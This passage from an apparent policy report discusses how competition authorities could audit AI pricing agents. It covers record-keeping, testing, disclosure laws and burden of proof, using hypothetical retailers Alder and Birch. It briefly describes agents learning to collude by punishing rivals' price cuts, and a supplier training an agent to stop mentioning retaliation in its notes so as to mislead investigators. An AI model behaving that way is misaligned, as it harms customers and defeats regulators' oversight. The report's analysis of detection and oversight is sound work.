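Authorities' use of AI is most advanced in reading evidence. Lithuania's Competition Council has tried an AI platform that searches documents for signs of collusion. McCann FitzGerald reports that the platform completed a task in one week that would normally take several months, though the trials' overall results were mixed. The CMA is also accelerating its use of specialised AI to analyse evidence. Its competition investigations lasted 37 months on average over the last three years, so saving a few months would be useful, especially if a supplier keeps replacing the model under investigation.

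An authority could extend this from documents to code and logs. It might ask a language model to find every place where Alder's software uses Birch's price and give the line number of each. An engineer could easily check the places the model found, but not the ones it missed. To estimate how many it misses, officials could plant known examples in a copy of the code. If they planted 50 and the model found 45, it would probably miss about one in ten similar passages.

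Rebuilding a market in a simulation is an established research method, as the work of Calvano and colleagues and of Keppo and colleagues shows, but using AI to build the simulation for an investigation is best treated as a proposal. A coding tool could write much of the program and fit it to the retailers' sales records. But it could also produce 500 plausible versions of customer demand, and an investigator could pick the one that makes the retailers look guilty. The authority should instead choose the version that best predicts sales the tool has not seen, for example by fitting each version to sales from January to April and testing it on May.

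Another proposal is to generate test cases with AI. A language model could write hundreds of market situations for Alder's agent, including ones an economist might not think of, such as a rival that sells out halfway through a price war. But if each of 1,000 situations has a 1% chance of producing a suspicious pattern by luck, about ten will do so. The authority should therefore use the results to form a suspicion, then test it on new situations with a pass mark fixed beforehand.

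Monitoring a settlement may not need much AI. An ordinary program could check every night that RealPage's training data was old enough to comply with its settlement. AI would be more useful for terms about what people say at meetings, because a language model could read the agendas and emails and pass on anything doubtful to the monitor. This too is a proposal, and firms would reasonably want limits on which emails the model could read.

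### Why an accurate screen flags mostly innocent markets

When collusion is rare, even a very accurate screen flags more innocent markets than colluding ones. This is true, for example, of a screen that catches 95% of colluding markets and wrongly flags only 5% of the others.

If an authority used it on 10,000 markets, the share of innocent markets among those flagged would depend heavily on how common collusion was:

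| Share of the 10,000 markets with collusion | Colluding markets flagged | Innocent markets flagged | Share of flags that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |

The last row might represent markets where someone has already complained. A tool like BRAVA is much more reliable when officials already have a reason to be suspicious, which is a strong argument for using it to check tips.

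A second screen can also help. If it is also 95% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the 590 flagged markets in the first row shrink to about 115, of which 90 are real cases. In practice, the two screens would often make the same mistakes, for example when a rise in wholesale prices triggered both.

False alarms also take up the authority's time. If an economist needed a week to check each flag, 590 flags would keep 13 economists busy for about a year. An authority with few specialists might do better with a stricter screen that caught only 60 of the 100 colluding markets, as long as it flagged far fewer innocent ones.

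### Explaining the authority's own AI

It would be awkward for an authority to accuse a firm of not understanding its AI while relying on AI it could not explain itself. De Cooman argues in *Outsmarting Pac Man With AI* that officials cannot give reasons for a decision if they do not know how their screening system weighs its inputs. Publishing a large language model's weights would not solve this, because nobody could read the reasons from them.

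The objection is weaker if the AI only finds evidence that people can then judge for themselves. Michelin, one of the tyre manufacturers, challenged the Commission's decision to inspect it, arguing that its grounds were not serious enough. The EU's General Court upheld the inspection for the main period under suspicion, which McCann FitzGerald attributes to the combination of automated analysis and manual review. The court annulled the decision for an earlier period because the screening had not found strong enough evidence of coordination then.

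This is encouraging for authorities, but the case was about whether the Commission could inspect a company, which requires much less evidence than finding that it broke the law. The evidence was also unusually easy to check, because a judge can read a manager's statement about future prices. Reading would not be enough to check a score of 0.93 from a model that has analysed two retailers' price histories.

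An authority could avoid most of this problem by presenting the underlying evidence instead of the AI's conclusion. If a language model classified a note by Alder's agent as a plan to retaliate, the court should see the note and the result of replaying the decision without the note. If the authority relies on an AI tool's output, it should disclose every result and let the firm repeat the analysis, as with a simulation, which requires keeping the exact version of the tool and its instructions. Authorities should keep these records because they will expect Alder to keep similar ones.

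### Confidential data and dependence on suppliers

Alder's pricing logs would be valuable to Birch, and possibly to the company that supplied the AI the authority used to read them. If officials sent the logs to the supplier's servers, Alder would have to trust both the authority and the supplier. Canada's Competition Bureau is building a secure platform called COMPASS so that its staff can use generative AI on sensitive data. The CNMC uses its procurement database only for its competition directorate's investigations.

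The conflict is more serious when the authority is investigating the supplier. The CMA has designated Google under the digital markets regime and begun investigating Microsoft's business software, and both companies sell AI tools. If the CMA used one of these tools to analyse evidence about its maker, the company might learn what investigators were searching for. Even if the contract and technical safeguards prevented this, other firms would have reason to doubt the result.

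If the CMA reviewed Alder's logs with the same language model that sets Alder's prices, the reviewing model might share the pricing agent's errors. For example, a model that tends to explain price-matching as a response to demand might accept that explanation when it read the agent's notes.

An authority can reduce these risks by running a downloadable model on its own computers. The model would probably be less capable than the best commercial ones, but officials could keep the same version for the whole case, and the logs would stay on the authority's computers. Officials could also have a second model from another company repeat the most important parts of the review. The planted examples would show whether the downloadable model was good enough.

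Authorities can depend on outside suppliers for their applications as well as for the models. Spain developed its first search tool for tenders entirely in-house, but the CNMC's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2025) records a contract for outside development and maintenance of its AI applications. Outside help may be the quickest way to get good software, but the CNMC still needs enough experts of its own to tell whether an update has made an application worse.

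### Sharing experts and tools

Few authorities can afford a specialist in every technique, so sharing specialists makes sense. The European Competition Network, which links the Commission with national authorities, has a working group on digital investigations and AI. The CMA chairs the International Competition Network's group for technologists. The CNMC is talking to the US Department of Justice about providing training on BRAVA.

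An EU-funded project called DICE, launched in January 2026, aims to improve the AI skills of 15 European competition authorities through online courses, workshops and practical labs. The training should help these authorities ask better questions and recognise a bad test, but it is unlikely to teach case officers how to rebuild a pricing agent.

Lending staff is more immediately useful. Several national authorities have sent experts to the Commission's Digital Markets Act team, and the Commission has a pool of outside experts under contract for the same work. The CMA can also require reports from skilled persons in its digital markets cases. Outside experts can have conflicts of interest, since the people who best understand a supplier's pricing agent may have worked for the supplier or may hope to.

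Authorities could share software more easily than evidence. Alder's logs are confidential, so the CMA could not simply send them to its counterpart in Madrid. But a program that simulates a market, runs two pricing agents and forces one to cut its price contains no confidential information. One authority could build it, others could check the code, and each could then add its own confidential data. A smaller authority could run the test on two local retailers without hiring its own team to write the program.

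## Duties on firms to keep records, disclose and test

A program for testing pricing agents is of little use if firms have kept nothing to run in it. In the UK, firms must preserve evidence only once they know of or suspect an investigation, which may be too late. Lawmakers could instead impose duties that apply before anyone suspects a firm. Most recent American laws on pricing algorithms protect customers from prices based on their personal data, so they give an authority very little evidence about collusion.

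### Keeping model versions and decision logs

The duty to keep records would have to fall on both Alder and the model's supplier. Alder can log the data its agent received and the prices it charged, but only the supplier can preserve a copy of the model.

The 2025 market study by the Competition Commission of India (CCI), *Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, already recommends that firms keep audit logs when they audit their own AI systems. Its self-audit checklist includes whether the firm has a record of the algorithm's behaviour and of changes to it. The guidance is not legally binding, as Outlook Business' *Why India's Antitrust Agency Has Its Eyes On AI* notes, so firms can ignore it. The CCI's chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, described it as "an initial step" in ANI's *CCI issues guidance note advising enterprises to conduct self-audits on AI tools* (2026).

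Firms would have to keep the log for several years, and five seems a reasonable minimum. The two poster sellers kept to their deal for more than four years before one reported it, so a firm that deleted entries after six months would have had almost nothing left from that period.

Storing a record of every pricing decision would cost Alder little. If Alder sold 5,000 products and its agent reconsidered every price once an hour, the agent would make about 44 million decisions a year. At 10 kilobytes each, a year's log would take up about 440 gigabytes, and at 2p per gigabyte a month, Alder would pay less than £10 a month to store it. Building the log and checking that it works would cost more. Recording only price changes would save space, but it would omit the decisions that investigators most want to see, which are those that left the price at £240.

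The main objection is that a detailed log can do harm. A competitor that stole it would learn how Alder sets its prices, and if Alder personalised its prices, the log would also contain customer information. These are good reasons to encrypt the log and leave out customers' names. Firms may also worry that customers' lawyers will demand the log in a damages claim. That is a reason to make the duty compulsory, because firms with a lot to hide would otherwise keep less detailed logs.

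### A minimum record for each price

The table shows what Alder and Birch would each need to save for every decision, using Alder's decision at noon on 14 June as an example.

| Field | Example | Audit it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agent decided at 12:00, price went live at 12:01 | Establishing which retailer moved first and how quickly the other reacted |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version number and the settings | Testing the system that set this price, not its replacement |
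| Inputs | Birch's price of £240, wholesale price of £150, the week's sales | Replaying the decision with one input changed, and checking for confidential data |
| Instructions | The full prompt and the agent's own notes | Testing other wordings, or removing a line from the notes to see whether the price changes |
| Alternatives and their probabilities | £229 with 10%, £240 with 90% | Calculating regret from the firm's price experiments |
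| Human changes | None, or who changed the price, from what and why | Finding someone to interview, and comparing how often managers blocked cuts and increases |

The probabilities would be the hardest field to fill in. If a language-model agent just writes "£240", nobody knows how likely it was to choose £229. Alder could rerun each decision 20 times and count the answers, but this would multiply the cost by 20 and would still miss a price with a 2% probability about two-thirds of the time. Alder would do better to have the agent set the probabilities and let ordinary software draw the price, as Bichler and colleagues did in one of their experiments. A list of prices the agent mentioned in its reasoning would not be enough for the regret test.

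Investigators must also be able to match each sale in Alder's accounts to the price in force at the time.

A firm could rewrite its log after learning of an investigation. To help the authority detect this, the firm's software could send it a hash of the log every night. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The authority could use the hash to check later whether the log had changed, without learning anything about the firm's prices. It could not use the hash to check whether the firm had recorded the truth.

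A marketplace could keep much the same record for its rankings, listing the candidate products and their scores instead of the possible prices. An authority could then replay past searches even if the marketplace had since replaced the ranking system.

### Telling customers that an algorithm sets the price

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has been in force since 10 November 2025. Most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" near the price. According to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025), the Act exempts insurers, other regulated financial firms and some transport and delivery services that use location to price trips. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of $1,000 per violation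 without proving that any customer was harmed, but customers cannot sue under the Act, according to the law firm BCLP.

The label may persuade a customer to compare prices elsewhere, but an investigator would learn nothing from it about Alder and Birch, whose agents use costs, sales and each other's public prices. Duane Morris' *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) distinguishes the personalised pricing that the Act covers from algorithms that respond to general market conditions.

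Several newer laws ban the use of personal data in pricing outright. New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, after Maryland and Connecticut had passed similar bans, and the governor was still reviewing it at the time of the report (Godoy, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, 2026). New Jersey's governor signed a ban and a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels in July (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). The New York City Council has also approved a ban (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*).

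The One Fair Price Act would help investigators a little more than the others, because companies would also have to disclose prices that an algorithm changes automatically. An authority could look for markets where every seller displayed this notice, but it would not know which software they used or when they adopted it.

### The US bill and its reports to authorities

The most relevant proposal for auditing is the *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced in January 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 232 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

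Under section 3, the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission could send a written request to any firm that used or distributed a pricing algorithm. The section does not require them to suspect a breach first. The firm would normally have 30 days to report:

- who developed and distributed the algorithm
- whether it sets prices by itself and whether a person reviews them
- the rules or processes it uses
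- the data it uses, including training data, and where and how often the firm collects them
- whether it charges customers different prices for the same product, and on what basis
- any changes the firm made between receiving the request and certifying the report

These reports would be confidential. An agency could use them to find out quickly whether competitors shared a supplier or confidential data. It could also ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, for technical help understanding the reports.

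These disclosures would be much less useful for an opaque system. Alder could describe its agent's goal and data, but it could not truthfully explain why the agent chose £240. The request for changes also covers the wrong period. If an agency wrote to Alder in September, Alder would have to report changes made from then on, but it is unclear whether it would have to report the model replacement in May. The section also doesn't require firms to keep old versions or run a test, so an agency might receive an accurate report about a system that was not involved in the conduct.

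Section 6 would also require firms with annual revenue of at least $5 million to tell customers, before they bought something, that an algorithm had set or recommended the price. The firm would have to name any outside company that had developed or distributed the algorithm. That name would probably matter more to investigators than to shoppers, because it could reveal, for example, that three competing hotels used the same tool.

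The bill defines a pricing algorithm as "any computational process" that uses data to set or recommend a price, which seems to include a simple spreadsheet formula. Almost every large shop might therefore have to display the label, and customers might soon learn to ignore it.

Laws also differ in their definitions. New York's disclosure law defines an algorithm as an automated process that follows a set of rules (according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation), while a California law on shared pricing tools covers "any methodology". Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue that fragmented and vague legislation leaves platforms and their users unsure how to avoid penalties. This is a fair complaint where a retailer must comply with a different rule in every state, but it could equally support one clear national law.

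Too much public detail about algorithms could help firms collude. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Balancing Efficiency and Consumer Welfare*, warn that firms could keep prices high by making their algorithms easy for competitors to interpret. If Alder publicly promised that its agent would match any price cut within an hour, Birch would have less reason to cut its price. The CCI's guidance recommends giving stakeholders a general description of the main factors behind AI decisions, but excludes details that might facilitate anticompetitive outcomes.

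A confidential register would avoid this problem. Each firm would tell the authority which pricing system it used, who supplied it, and when it was switched on or replaced. Researchers studying German petrol stations had to infer adoption dates that such a register would have given them. Updating an entry would take a few minutes, so the register could include small firms.

### Testing for collusion before and during use

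The CCI's guidance tells firms to test their AI systems for unintended anticompetitive effects and to conduct controlled experiments. Its checklist asks whether the firm has evaluated the algorithm for potential collusive outcomes and whether it has a procedure for checking updates. But the guidance doesn't specify a test method or a standard for passing, so a firm could satisfy both items after one easy test.

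A stricter duty could require Alder to test its agent in a simulated market before launch, by forcing the other seller to cut its price and checking whether the agent punished the cut. Alder would repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model or a manager changed the instruction. After launch, an alert could go to a manager if the price stayed more than 10% above its launch level for a month while the wholesale price was flat. The rise from £200 to £240 was 20%, so someone at Alder would have been alerted and looked into it. The CCI also recommends triggers for human review and a way to suspend an algorithm quickly.

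Alder cannot run the most informative test, because it does not have Birch's agent. Getting a copy from Birch would give Alder its competitor's pricing strategy, which could itself break competition law. Alder could instead test its agent against a copy of itself. This may be a fairly strict test, because in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, agents with the same instructions and information usually charged more than mismatched ones. But the test could miss an algorithm that had learned to collude only with its actual competitor.

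A firm could also learn from the test how to overcharge, because the results would show a manager which instruction leads to the highest prices. Firms should therefore have to keep every result, including those for instructions they never used. An authority could then see what the manager knew when choosing an instruction.

Repeated testing would be hardest on small firms. The protocol for Alder and Birch used 90 runs in which two agents each made 1,000 decisions, or 180,000 decisions in total. At 1p per decision, a full test would cost £1,800. Alder sells 3,000 coffee machines a month. At £200 each, it would earn £150,000 a month above the wholesale price, so it could afford the test. A shop that sold 30 a month at the same price would earn £1,500, less than the cost of one test. The supplier could test each model once for all its clients, but the results would also depend on each client's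 prompt. A sensible compromise would be for the supplier to test a range of standard prompts and for clients to run their own tests only if they used different ones.

Lawmakers could also regulate how the algorithms work. Marty and Warin mention proposals to require some randomness in prices, ban algorithms that respond too quickly and uniformly to competitors, and stop competitors from using the same pricing service. Randomness seems the most useful of these for auditors, because random prices would also supply the sales data for a regret test. Slower reactions could make undercutting more profitable, but customers would sometimes wait longer for a competitor to match a lower price.

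### Naming someone who is answerable

A named person would approve the agent's instruction, receive the alerts and answer the authority's questions. The American bill would require a firm's chief executive, chief economist, chief technology officer or an officer of similar authority to certify its report under penalty of perjury. The CCI's checklist covers whether the firm has clearly assigned responsibility and how employees should escalate a concern.

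These duties would restore some of the value of interviews. The officer might not know why the agent charged £240, but could say who chose the instruction, which tests the firm ran and how it responded to alerts. The duties might also help leniency policy, because an officer who has read a test report describing how price cuts were punished has something specific to take to the CMA, even if the conduct might not amount to a cartel.

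The law should require officers to certify only what they can check, such as the model version, the data sources, the test results and every human change. If they had to certify a full explanation of how a language model chooses prices, they would take the blame for a system that nobody understands. No officer could honestly certify such an explanation, and a cautious officer might sign something too vague to be useful.

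Appointing an officer would cost a large company little. In a shop with ten employees, the officer would probably be the owner, who rents the agent because the shop cannot afford a pricing analyst. It would be reasonable to require the owner to keep the log and read the alerts, but not to understand the model.

### Allowing only explainable systems

The most restrictive rule would prohibit firms from letting a system set prices if they could not explain its decisions. No law discussed here does this, but the CCI's guidance tells firms to "maintain explainability of key algorithm functions". The CMA says businesses must make sure they understand the technology behind their commercial decisions.

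Neither sets a standard for a good explanation. Alder could meet the CCI's criterion with a clear but wrong explanation from its own agent. A stricter standard could effectively ban language-model agents from pricing, and customers would lose some of the benefits. The CMA notes that automated pricing can lower firms' costs and barriers to entry, which may increase competition.

An explainable system can also weaken competition. The rule "match any competitor's price cut within one second" is clear, but it gives competitors little reason to cut their prices. A ban on opaque systems might therefore push firms towards simple rules that keep prices just as high.

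Marty and Warin distinguish natural opacity, which comes from a system's complexity, from constructed opacity, which a firm creates deliberately, potentially to hinder regulators. This distinction suggests a narrower rule. A firm would be allowed to use a complex model if it could reproduce past decisions and let the authority test them, but it could not deliberately make the system harder to examine. Alder could then keep its agent, but its supplier could not try to mislead investigators by training the agent to stop mentioning retaliation in its notes.

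### Whether the firm should have to prove its innocence

Normally a competition authority has to prove that firms broke the law. Marty and Warin describe a proposal to reverse this burden in markets with few sellers, heavy use of algorithms and lasting, parallel high prices that costs do not explain. The authority could presume that the firms had coordinated, and the firms would have to show that their algorithms worked independently and pro-competitively.

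There is a reasonable case for placing these duties on the firm, which chose the system, profits from it and can access it more easily than the authority can. If ignorance is a complete defence, a firm benefits from not examining its system. The Australian appeal judges made a related point when they held Trivago's silence about its own algorithm against it.

But most firms that look suspicious may be innocent. The screen in the earlier example covered 1,000 markets and flagged 16 with collusion and 49 without. If each market had two sellers, 98 innocent firms would have to clear themselves so that the authority could catch 32 guilty ones. The proposal requires more than a simple screen, but an authority can easily miss a cost or a change in demand. In the EU, firms facing fines are also presumed innocent, a principle the Court relied on in Eturas.

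It is also unclear what Alder would have to prove. Its agent reads Birch's prices and so does not ignore Birch, but no competent shopkeeper ignores a rival's prices. A large firm could hire economists to argue the point, while a small one might switch the agent off even if it had been lowering prices. Marty and Warin themselves warn that strict rules could discourage useful pricing tools.

Exempting firms below a certain revenue would not fully solve this. In the German petrol study, margins rose most in markets with two or three stations, and an independent station in such a market could fall below the threshold. A better exemption might depend on how many competitors customers can choose from.

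The American bill's presumption is narrower than the proposal Marty and Warin describe, because it depends on what data the algorithm used, not on suspicious prices. The bill would ban pricing algorithms that use, or were trained on, competitors' non-public data. If two firms in the same or related markets used such an algorithm, a court would presume that a defendant using it had made an agreement in restraint of trade. A firm that had neither developed nor distributed the algorithm could escape the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence" that it did not know about the data or could not reasonably have known. An authority could often prove where the data came from by tracing it, and the firm would have a specific fact to contest. The presumption would not apply to Alder and Birch if their models had used only public data.

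California considered a similar presumption. Early drafts of AB 325 would have presumed an agreement in certain cases involving competitors' non-public data, and would have banned the use of such data in pricing algorithms (CalMatters, 2025). Lawmakers dropped both provisions, which Morgan Lewis (2025) interprets as a sign that they were worried about discouraging innovation.

The final law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "common pricing algorithms", which two or more parties use and which draw on competitors' data to influence prices. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from a state agency, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, to companies in the petrol market, quotes the law's main provisions. A firm may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's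 recommended price.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint now only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. It does not have to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. The change applies to conspiracy claims under California's antitrust law generally, not only those about algorithms. Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand the firms' records, but they still have to prove the conspiracy. The law firm Paul Weiss quotes a legislative analysis, according to which businesses using their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected" by the restriction on shared algorithms.

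Authorities could use a similar compromise in cases about opaque systems. Once an authority had a well-supported suspicion, the firm would have to produce its log, make the relevant model version available and help replay the decisions. The authority would still have to prove the infringement. The court could hold it against a firm if it could not produce records it had a duty to keep, but a firm that had kept them properly would not lose just because the price still could not be explained.

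### Safe harbours and outside auditors

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal consequences if the firm meets conditions set in advance. For example, an authority could promise not to fine a firm for collusion by its pricing agent if the agent had passed an approved test, the firm had kept the minimum record and nobody had ignored an alert. This would give firms a reason to test their agents and make it less risky for a small shop to adopt a useful one.

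The safe harbour should not stop the CMA from ordering a change if Alder's agent passed its test in January and then learned to keep prices high with Birch's. It should also end when the supplier replaces the model, unless the new version passes the test too. It should never protect a manager who made a deal with a competitor or kept blocking the agent's price cuts. Whether customers could still claim damages is a harder choice. Allowing claims would give firms less reason to join, but barring them would leave customers to bear the losses if an agent wrongly passed the test.

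A firm should not be the only judge of whether it qualifies. Accredited outside auditors could run the tests to a standard set by the authority, so the authority would not have to test every system itself. But an auditor that Alder chose and paid would want Alder to hire it again. The authority could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list, collecting a standard fee from the firms and repeating a random sample of the tests. Auditors would also need to disclose any work for the suppliers of the agents they tested.

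If both suppliers cooperated, an outside auditor could also test Alder's and Birch's agents together, which neither retailer can do alone. The auditor could run copies of both agents in the same simulated market and report the result to the CMA without revealing either system to the other retailer. The CMA would then have the result before any customer complained.
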